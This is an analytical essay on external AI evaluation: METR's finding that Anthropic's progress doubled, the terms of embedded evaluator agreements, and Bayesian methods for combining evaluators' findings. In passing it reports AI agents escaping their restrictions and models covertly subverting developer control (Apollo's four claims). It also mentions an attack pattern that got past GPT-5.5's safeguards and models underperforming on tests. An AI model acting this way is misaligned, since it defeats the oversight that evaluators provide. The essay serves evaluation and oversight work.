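nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 coincided with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was of similar size and shape. It might therefore have had the same cause, with Anthropic simply getting the benefit later. nostalgebraist argues that if coding agents had provided a second boost on top of the first, the best models overall should be improving about four times as fast as in early 2024. Instead, each company shows a single doubling.

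This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's view of October 2026 only if reasoning training still caused most of the faster pace a year later. As the benefit from reasoning training faded, AI assistance could have made up the difference and kept the slope the same. Public scores can't distinguish these possibilities. METR saw evidence about individual stages of training that might distinguish them, but the public version doesn't break down the acceleration by stage.

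Davidson (2026) says in *Updates from METR report* that even people who doubt that AI caused the doubling in the speed of progress have reason to change their views. If AI added little research labour, the same effort must have been producing more progress than before. If AI added a lot, the doubling shows that more labour can speed up progress without an immediate shortage of computing for experiments. Davidson says this rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks but not the possibility that they appear later.

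#### How much faster the researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

In Cotra's model, capability grows through training compute and through better software, such as improved algorithms. AI assistance speeds up only the software. If c is the rate of improvement from compute and s the earlier rate from software, then doubling the total while c stays the same requires software to improve faster by a factor of

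(c + 2s) / s = 2 + c/s

This factor is 3 if compute and software used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as software. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the overall speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Software progress, in turn, needs both labour and computing for experiments. If the two are equally important and computing stays fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in software progress, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that the current figure for labour may be around 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty either way.

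Anthropic staff gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls on Slack, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This match with a rough modeled estimate is encouraging at best. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its wider survey of technical workers had already found that people report much larger gains in speed than in the value of their work.

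The same model shows why METR's July calculation didn't imply a doubling. If researchers' labour counts for 2.5 times as much, software progress speeds up by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. If compute and software contribute equally, overall progress then speeds up by a factor of only 1.3. To estimate the overall rate from public code figures, outsiders need to know how productive the code is, how much compute researchers have for experiments, and how fast training compute is growing, all of which Anthropic could supply.

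#### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

By Cotra's account, Anthropic's policy sets two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met both conditions.

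METR's ratio doesn't quite measure the first condition, because it compares recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. METR warned that an unusually slow historical rate could have made the acceleration look larger. If Anthropic had progressed 25% faster than the average during some earlier sustained period, a ratio of 2 against the average would be 1.6 against the policy's baseline.

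In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, in an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This wording leaves open whether Anthropic agrees with METR that progress had already doubled.

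### From "on trend" in June to twice as fast in November

METR had also tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, in a much shorter assessment. Accounts of that work described the results as consistent with progress staying on trend. Five months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Deeper access probably explains only part of the difference between the two findings.

The June tests measured what one model could do, while the November assessment measured how quickly a series of models was improving. A model can be exactly on the trend even when the trend has become steeper. A trend line drawn through models released since late 2025 would already include much of the acceleration, so a new model on that line would support the faster rate.

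Even against the older trend, one model is a weak test. By June, eight months after October 2025, Anthropic would have been about 9 points further along at 29 points a year than at 15. METR's short tests would have had to detect that gap in a single model, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. For Mythos Preview, two months earlier, the interval for METR's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

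The dates also matter, because by November METR could draw on several more months of progress and on models that in June did not exist or were available to few people. METR's account of the causes suggests that AI's contribution may also have grown during those months. A team with the same access in June might therefore have found a smaller acceleration, or been unable to distinguish it from a jump.

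The clearest sign of how much model access changed the estimate is its rise from about 1.7 to 1.9 when the newest internal models were added to the AECI trend. That increase partly reflects the passage of time, and it is much smaller than the spread from 1.1 to 2.9 that METR got by varying its analysis. The 1.7 figure came from an Anthropic system card and an index built mostly on internal benchmarks, so outsiders who relied on it were already using inside information that Anthropic had chosen to publish.

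Access had a bigger effect on the range of explanations METR could consider. Without it, METR could not have ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation or plotted the models Anthropic had not released, and would have had much less evidence about AI's share. Access may also have made METR more confident in the overall figure than the AECI analysis alone would justify, since METR rated the unpublished evidence as more informative. Mowshowitz says the assessment led many people to expect faster progress. Their new forecasts depend on METR's estimate, so they don't confirm it.

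On 20 November, METR published a partial comparison from outside, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In its tests of public models, abilities relevant to AI research were also improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR therefore reported fast progress that month both with and without internal data. However, tests of public models can't show how much of that progress came from Anthropic's use of AI, and Anthropic's unreleased models may already have been ahead of the public ones.

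## What deep access costs in independence and openness

To get deep access, evaluators have to sign an agreement with the developer that usually limits what they can publish. Someone who tests a public model through an API can release the questions, transcripts and scores, and anyone who doubts the result can run the test again. Outsiders can't repeat the work METR did during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, and they can read only part of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. An embedded evaluator may therefore learn much more about a model than an API tester but give readers less evidence to check.

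### Terms before the embedding agreements

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample clauses from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. One clause made the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester who signed it would have needed permission to tell readers what limits it had worked under. Several testers, including METR and Apollo Research, published their work after OpenAI reviewed it for confidentiality and accuracy.

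Anthropic's terms could be just as broad. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company checked the text. The reviewers had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced its arrangement for embedded evaluators in October 2026, and METR expected different terms for later work.

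### What the 2026 agreements cover

OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, quoted by Mowshowitz). The METR team at Anthropic has broader access. It can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

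| Arrangement | What the evaluator is assessing | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected public and unreleased models, snapshots, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
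| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, through the models' internals | Model internals |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one very large training run | The run's snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, and past transcripts |

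Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in the most detail. Transluce staff get six weeks on site, starting in early December, and can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. It plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027.

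Critics of OpenAI's programme object most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might discourage employees from raising serious worries. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

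#### Equipment and payment

Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's equipment and workspace, as METR's team uses Anthropic's, and OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing. Neither evaluator takes a fee. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. By contrast, OpenAI offered to pay all its outside testers in 2025. Some declined, and OpenAI said payment never depended on the results.

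Free tokens create a weaker conflict of interest than a fee does, because an evaluator can't keep them as income. But they make the evaluator depend on the company for the next assessment, since few nonprofits could afford to buy the same amount of computing.

### Who decides what readers see

The agreements differ most in what the developer can remove and what the evaluator can reveal about the removal.

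| Terms | What the developer can block | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample contracts, 2025 | Any publication it has not approved | Only what OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic and METR, misalignment review | The whole review, or any part | METR disclosed the veto and that Anthropic made no redactions |
| Anthropic and METR, November assessment | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
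| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Confidential information, and unconfirmed information from employees | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Under the October arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

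Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that someone switched off a monitor for part of a training run. If Apollo found no proof in the monitoring records and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat the story. The rule keeps mistaken hearsay out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish true statements that are hard to document.

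Transluce faces the most restrictive rule on unreleased models. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only for released models. Readers will therefore see no results for internal models, which outsiders are least able to assess for themselves. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee has some authority over the company but is not external to it.

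### How redaction affected METR's November report

In its study of research acceleration, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help rival developers speed up their own work.

The reason is plausible, because anyone trying to explain why one company's models are improving faster will look at its training methods, use of computing and experimental results, which competitors would also want to see. Redaction is therefore likely to remove the best evidence from an assessment of research acceleration, even if the company isn't trying to hide an embarrassing result. But readers can't check whether every redaction was necessary.

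A broad right to redact doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but removed nothing, probably because the reviewers had worked only from its internal risk report and had few secrets to reveal. After its spring 2026 pilot with four developers, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where its report noted it. The question asked and the material the evaluator saw seem to matter at least as much as the wording of the agreement.

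#### What readers can still check

The November report has a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR says this table and notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing. They can also redraw the published trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores, analyse it in other ways, and compare it with public scores, as outsiders did within weeks. Later models will show whether the trend continued.

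Readers can't check how METR got from the hidden evidence to its overall judgement. Suppose an evaluator has ten equally strong pieces of evidence, five pointing to a large speedup and five to a small one, and the developer removes four of those pointing to a large speedup. Readers then see five pieces for a small speedup and one for a large one, although the evaluator saw an even balance. The evaluator's freedom to state its own conclusion protects readers from being misled by the remaining evidence, but only if they trust its judgement.

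Redactions could also expire. One sample clause that OpenAI published in 2025 ended confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. A similar term for redacted evidence would eventually let readers check an evaluator's judgement, though too late to affect decisions about the models assessed.

Evaluators can sometimes also tell readers what a company has redacted. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and summarised the redactions in the public version. Readers still had to trust METR's account of the hidden passages, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word alone.

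### "Access is not evidence"

A team can spend months inside a company and still publish little more than an opinion. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results of such access are useful.

Cotra (2026) raises a similar worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Under those conditions, readers learn little from an evaluator's approval. Cotra would rather evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

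Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could learn from each other's safety practices, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. And readers could tell careful evaluators from careless or overly friendly ones, which is almost impossible if they see only a verdict.

In Cotra's view, METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this ideal, though METR published its methods without its prompts or code. The November assessment fell much further short, perhaps partly because of its subject. A company can explain how its agents escaped their restrictions without helping competitors build better models, but it can't easily explain why its research has sped up without helping them.

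#### Testing stated claims

Apollo Research's pilot responds to the objection by dividing a broad question about safety into four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Safeguards would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

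This wording is slightly changed from OpenAI's. Apollo Research presents the same four points as open questions, for example whether training creates such an incentive. Questions are safer, because an evaluator who sets out to test the claim that "models have not attempted subversion" may start looking for confirmation.

When a verdict is split into separate claims, readers can see which parts have support. Apollo might find good evidence about training and very little about internal use, and its reports will list questions it couldn't assess. The claims also depend on each other. If safeguards can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record of internal use means much less, because attempts may have gone unnoticed.

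This approach works only if the claims are precise enough for evidence to count against them. It also can't make up for evidence that OpenAI removes. Apollo has the right to explain how its terms limited its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". This helps readers decide how much to trust each answer, but it doesn't let them recheck it.

### Future access, jobs and money

An evaluator who wants to return next year has a reason to avoid annoying the company. Transluce, for instance, will probably be writing its report while it and OpenAI settle the details of the broader assessment planned for early 2027. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Nothing suggests that it has rejected anyone for being too critical, but evaluators might choose people they expect the company to approve.

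METR's record is evidence against the strongest version of this worry. In May 2026, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few months later. But one example can't show how other evaluators behave, and METR is unusually well known. A smaller group that lost access after a critical report might be reluctant to complain publicly.

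Evaluators also have a stake in the policy debate. Apollo Research said in September that meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. In the same post, it said it had been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Its technical arguments may still be right, but the organisations best placed to make them would often get the resulting work.

#### The evaluators' own standards

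The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter sets conditions meant to deal with these pressures. Developers should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They should also be able to talk to relevant staff one to one. Developers could redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

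Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's report could fit the letter's exception for intellectual property. OpenAI's rules on talking to staff do not meet the letter's standards. Its ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models does not meet them either, unless every such result falls under one of the exceptions.

The letter recommends AEF-1, a standard from the same forum. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations and includes a checklist of conflicts and restrictions for evaluators to complete. METR used it for the spring pilot, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI.

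#### Gaps in AEF-1

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard misses many ordinary conflicts of interest. For example, the checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not those who have recently left, finished consulting work or received a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months.

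One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman found this in the disclosures METR published with its report, so readers could have learned about the conflict, but only because METR disclosed more than the checklist asked. Bak-Coleman also points out that a contributor to METR's pilot report on four developers had previously left OpenAI, one of the four. The report's checklist did not mention this connection.

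An evaluator can also have financial ties to a competitor of the developer it works for. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses models for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. According to a report in The Information relayed by Mowshowitz, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

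These examples reveal gaps in the rules, but they don't show that a job offer or investment changed a finding, so they don't support Bak-Coleman's description of the evaluations as "clearly captured". The gaps are still worth closing. Readers who doubt a public API test can rerun it, whatever its author's finances, but when they can't see the evidence, they have to rely more on the evaluator's independence.

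Stricter rules, such as a long ban, would exclude some of the best evaluators, because many of the people who know how to assess frontier models have worked at the companies that build them. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have an intermediate rule for their guideline panels. A member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an evaluator negotiating for a job at Anthropic could help analyse its data without a say in the overall verdict.

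### Leaks, legal risk and workload

Companies have their own reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators on site may come across secrets unrelated to their assessment. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they take certain other jobs. A company may also fear that evaluators will uncover something that leads to a lawsuit. Clear rules on publication and on demands from courts would reduce this risk but not remove it.

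Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for accessing public models and used a large amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information leaked in either incident, but it still treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

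On-site work can reduce the danger because the sensitive material never has to leave the company's machines. De facto white-box access protects the weights in a similar way, since evaluators work through the developer's servers. Evaluators' unpublished tests also need protection, because if a developer keeps a copy, the questions may end up in training data and inflate the next model's score. OpenAI's 2025 account of its testing programme lists zero data retention as an option where needed, meaning the company doesn't store what testers send or receive.

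Some of these protections make evaluators less independent. A team that works on the developer's laptops may find it harder to keep its tests private or to investigate something without the company noticing. Supervision protects trade secrets, but it may also discourage employees from speaking frankly.

The work also takes up staff time on both sides. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard contracts and a named contact at the company. Developers may also want extra time before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out. A delay protects the public when the finding is a security hole that attackers could use, but it may leave the public unaware that a model already in use is more dangerous than the company has said.

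### What laws and pledges require

None of the current rules clearly gives an outside evaluator the kind of access METR has at Anthropic. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code doesn't define "appropriate" access, so a developer and an evaluator could both cite it when arguing over whether an API is enough. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet their duties under the AI Act some other way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public summary of how it meets the code and the safety framework that California law requires.

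An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further on audits. It requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such an audit could show that a company followed its own procedures without producing any new estimate of what its models can do.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, which signed it. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, apparently allows a much narrower arrangement than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

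The companies' own policies give them even more discretion. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it works with third parties "when available and feasible". Inspectors in other industries don't depend on an invitation. Charnock and colleagues cite US laws covering on-site inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. AI evaluators still mostly have to negotiate for access. If a developer refuses an important request, the evaluators can usually do little more than appeal to its executives or board, or make the refusal public.

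### Repeatable tests and trusted judgements

An API test is usually shallow, but other people can repeat it. If one team reports that a public model can break into a simulated network, another can run the same attack, change the scaffold or check the transcripts for cheating. Readers soon no longer have to rely on the first team's reputation. But repeating API tests won't show how a company's staff use its unreleased models, or why its research has sped up.

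An embedded evaluator can investigate those questions, but readers have to trust that the company showed the evaluator the relevant records, that the evaluator interpreted them sensibly, and that the redactions didn't hide a serious weakness in the argument. A right to disclose redactions helps with the last of these but does little about records the evaluator never knew existed.

A second embedded team could provide some of the checking that the public can't. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to host several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. If two teams with separate funding saw the same confidential evidence and reached the same conclusion, readers would have more reason to believe it, even with the evidence redacted. OpenAI's four assessors don't yet provide this check because each has a different subject, but they might if OpenAI gave two of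 them the same question and records.

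## How to read a disagreement between evaluators

Two teams may report different things about the same model because one of them is wrong, or because they tested different versions or answered different questions. A reader can check first whether both teams assessed the same thing, then whether their results conflict, and then which team could have seen the evidence that would settle the disagreement. Readers who start by comparing access will tend to side with the team that had more of it, even when the teams' findings don't conflict.

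### Did both teams assess the same thing?

OpenAI distinguishes three claims that an evaluation can support: that a model can do something when evaluators try hard to elicit it, that its safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack, or that it outperforms another model under the same conditions. Results can seem contradictory because they support different claims. For example, AISI's expert testers found one attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the harmful hacking requests OpenAI had given them, and built a scaffold that kept applying it over many turns. A team that spent a day trying simple prompts might have reported that the safeguards held, which could also be correct as a claim about casual users.

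Two parties can also agree on a conclusion but disagree about whether the argument for it is good enough. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low in early 2026, but did not agree that Anthropic's report had shown this.

The next things to compare are the model versions, safeguards and budgets. The arguments about o3's mathematics and Mythos Preview's hacking came largely from comparing different versions of the same model. Budgets can matter as much. On AISI's simulated network attacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and scores were still rising at the higher limit.

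Two evaluators who report results on the same benchmark may not have run the same test. OpenAI long reported results on 477 of the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic came to use all 500. A model that solved 382 of the 477 would score 80 per cent, but its score on the full set could be from 76 to 81 per cent, depending on the other 23 tasks.

The teams' methods don't have to match in every respect. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to grade all models by the same criteria, but to adapt prompts and settings to each model if they want to find the most it can do. Two teams with different prompts may both be making a fair attempt to measure the same capability, but they may disagree about identical work if their grading rules differ.

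### Do the results conflict?

Two lower bounds never conflict. If one team shows that a model can solve at least 40 of 100 tasks and another shows that it can solve at least 60, both bounds hold, provided the successes are genuine, but the second is more informative. Combining the results may give a higher bound than either does alone. If the first team got the model to solve 8 tasks that the second team didn't, the model can solve at least 68.

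A conflict arises when one team claims a ceiling that the other team's result exceeds. Evaluators don't always make clear whether they are claiming a ceiling. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call a result a lower bound if the score was still improving when they had pushed elicitation as far as they could.

Success rates can also make teams seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose one team reports that a model's attack fails 95 per cent of the time, and another reports that the model can carry it out. If each attempt costs $10, the expected cost of a success is $10/0.05 = $200, which many attackers could afford. OpenAI suggests reporting this cost alongside the success rate.

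### Who could have seen the deciding evidence?

If a conflict remains, the reader can ask what evidence would settle it. A transcript of a genuine success shows that a model can do a task, and a team with only API access can produce one. Checking whether the model had seen the answers in training may require the training data. If the claim is about what the public can do with a product, the team that tested the product has the most direct evidence, even if the other team had deeper access.

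The team with more access overall may still lack the evidence needed to settle a disagreement. METR's team at Anthropic in November had internal records that no outsider had, but it didn't have access to the unreleased models. A team that tested one of those models through the API after its release would be better placed to say whether the model could do a particular task.

Readers should judge how reliable each team is before considering which team's answer they prefer. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) illustrates why with the example of two friends who judge who won each of a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If one friend assumed in every disagreement that the other was probably wrong, that friend would become confident of being the better judge without any evidence for it. A reader who trusts evaluators less whenever they find less danger than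 the reader expected makes the same mistake.

### Combining a positive and a negative result

We can use Bayes' rule to combine two teams' findings as well as to interpret one team's. In the earlier invented example, 300 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability. The API team detects it in 50 per cent of the models that have it and reports it by mistake in 2 per cent of those that don't. For the deep-access team, these rates are 90 and 5 per cent.

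We assume for now that the teams' errors are independent: once we know whether a model has the capability, one team's finding doesn't help us predict the other's. We can then multiply the rates. For instance, the API team misses the capability and the deep-access team finds it in 300 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 135 models.

| API team's finding | Deep-access team's finding | Models with the capability | Models without it | Probability of the capability |
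|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 135 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Negative | Positive | 135 | 34.3 | 0.80 |
| Positive | Negative | 15 | 13.3 | 0.53 |
| Negative | Negative | 15 | 651.7 | 0.02 |

If only the deep-access team finds the capability, the probability that the model has it is 0.80, compared with 0.89 based on that team's finding alone. The API team's failure to find it lowers the probability only a little because that team misses the capability in half of the models that have it.

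If only the API team finds the capability, the probability that the model has it is 0.53. The deep-access team's failure lowers this from 0.91, but it is still well above the starting point of 0.30, so the failure doesn't cancel the API team's success. This result is also much rarer, occurring for about 28 models in 1,000, compared with 169 for which only the deep-access team finds the capability.

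The 0.53 probability applies to a reader who knows only that the API team reported a success. Someone who reads the transcript and sees that the model did the task in the intended way can almost rule out a false alarm. If such checks cut the API team's false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the probability would rise to 0.96.

### Shared tools, data and funding

The table is wrong if the teams tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both use a task with the same loophole, so the deep-access team repeats every false alarm the API team raises. Both teams would then wrongly flag 14 models instead of 0.7. Two positive findings would give a probability of 135/149, or 0.91, which is no higher than with the API team's finding alone.

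Two negative findings are weaker evidence when the teams share blind spots. If the API team also misses all 30 capable models that the deep-access team misses, the probability that a model is capable after two negative findings is 0.04 instead of 0.02, so the API team's negative finding adds no information.

If the deep-access team would find every real capability that the API team finds, a positive finding from the API team alone must be a false alarm. The figure of 0.53 applies only if the deep-access team can miss a real capability that the API team finds. This could happen because the teams used different scaffolds, or because the model succeeds only occasionally.

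In *Experts* (2001), Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds weight to a claim only if, given that the first has already endorsed it, the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A guru's followers don't meet this condition because they agree with the guru either way. *When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The loophole example doesn't need the general principle, because it specifies exactly how the teams' errors are linked.

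Shared funding sources can also lead evaluators to make the same errors. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have sponsored studies of more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't measure bias directly. But a reader shouldn't treat ten company-sponsored studies as ten independent checks.

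An AI developer can cause evaluators to make the same error even if it doesn't pay them. If it gives every team the same helpful-only model, and that model still performs below its ability on some tasks, every team's score will be too low. A team that repeats a developer's test to confirm the result can catch mistakes in how the developer ran it, but will reproduce any flaw in its design. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists confirming safety claims and adding methodological independence as separate benefits of outside assessments.

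### When to average

Averaging two evaluators' scores usually gives the wrong answer about capability. In the earlier worked example, the API team reported 49, the deep-access team reported 66, and the true ceiling was 70. The average is 57.5, below the 66 the model had already achieved. Failed elicitation only lowers a score, so averaging in a less thorough test makes the estimate worse.

Averaging the two teams' probabilities also gives the wrong answer. A negative finding from the API team gives a probability of 0.18, and a positive finding from the deep-access team gives 0.89. Their average is 0.53, but the correct combined probability is 0.80. If both findings are positive, the average is 0.90 and the correct figure is 0.99. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) calls this effect synergy. Two people's opinions can together justify more confidence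 than either person had, but an average can never exceed the higher of the two.

Averaging can be right for a noisy quantity such as research acceleration, where errors may go in either direction. Suppose two teams with separate data estimate that a company's progress sped up by factors of 2.0 and 1.4, with standard uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.3. Weighting each estimate by the inverse square of its uncertainty gives

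(2.0/0.4² + 1.4/0.3²) / (1/0.4² + 1/0.3²) ≈ 1.6

The combined uncertainty is about 0.24, smaller than either team's. Combining the estimates is valid only if both teams measured the same thing over the same period and their errors are independent. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's benchmark index, which gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, don't have independent errors because they use the same underlying scores. Averaging them wouldn't remove a flaw in those scores.

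Even when the quantity being measured is noisy, the reader's conclusion depends on what they average. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) gives an example in which two people each toss the same coin 20 times, and one gets 5 heads while the other gets 15. Averaging their probability curves for the coin's bias produces two humps, one towards tails and one towards heads. But together they got 20 heads in 40 tosses, which points to a roughly fair coin. Multiplying the curves and rescaling the result gives the right answer.

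### How far to trust evidence that nobody else can see

Pettigrew and Weisberg's method can also help when a team can't publish its evidence. If two teams start from the same probability and have independent evidence, a reader can combine their conclusions without seeing either team's evidence:

combined odds = API team's odds × deep-access team's odds / starting odds

Readers can combine the two teams' findings by multiplying the odds each team reached and dividing by the starting odds, where the odds are the probability that the model has the capability divided by the probability that it doesn't. The division avoids counting the starting odds twice, since both teams' odds already include them. After a positive finding from the API team and a negative one from the deep-access team, the combined odds are 10.7 × 0.045 / 0.43, or about 1.1, which matches the probability of 0.53 in the table.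 An embedded evaluator with secret evidence could therefore help readers by stating its probability before and after seeing that evidence.

This calculation assumes that the team's conclusion can be trusted. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the deep-access team's finding is worthless, perhaps because the company showed it misleading records, and that a worthless finding is equally likely to be positive or negative. A positive finding then raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.72 instead of 0.89. Publishing the evidence would let readers check for specific problems instead of relying on this general doubt.

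#### Better data or better judgement

Pettigrew and Weisberg distinguish database expertise, which is having more evidence, from analyst expertise, which is being better at interpreting it. Deep access gives a team more evidence but doesn't improve its judgement. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's acceleration rested largely on company records, so outsiders have good reason to accept it. METR's estimate that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration required much more interpretation, so it should change their views less.

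Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreement between peers who have the same evidence. Elga defends the equal weight view, which says that people who consider each other equally likely to be right should give each other's conclusions the same weight as their own. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that this ignores how well the original evidence supports each conclusion. On Kelly's view, someone who has analysed METR's published trend should still weigh the trend itself as well as METR's opinion.

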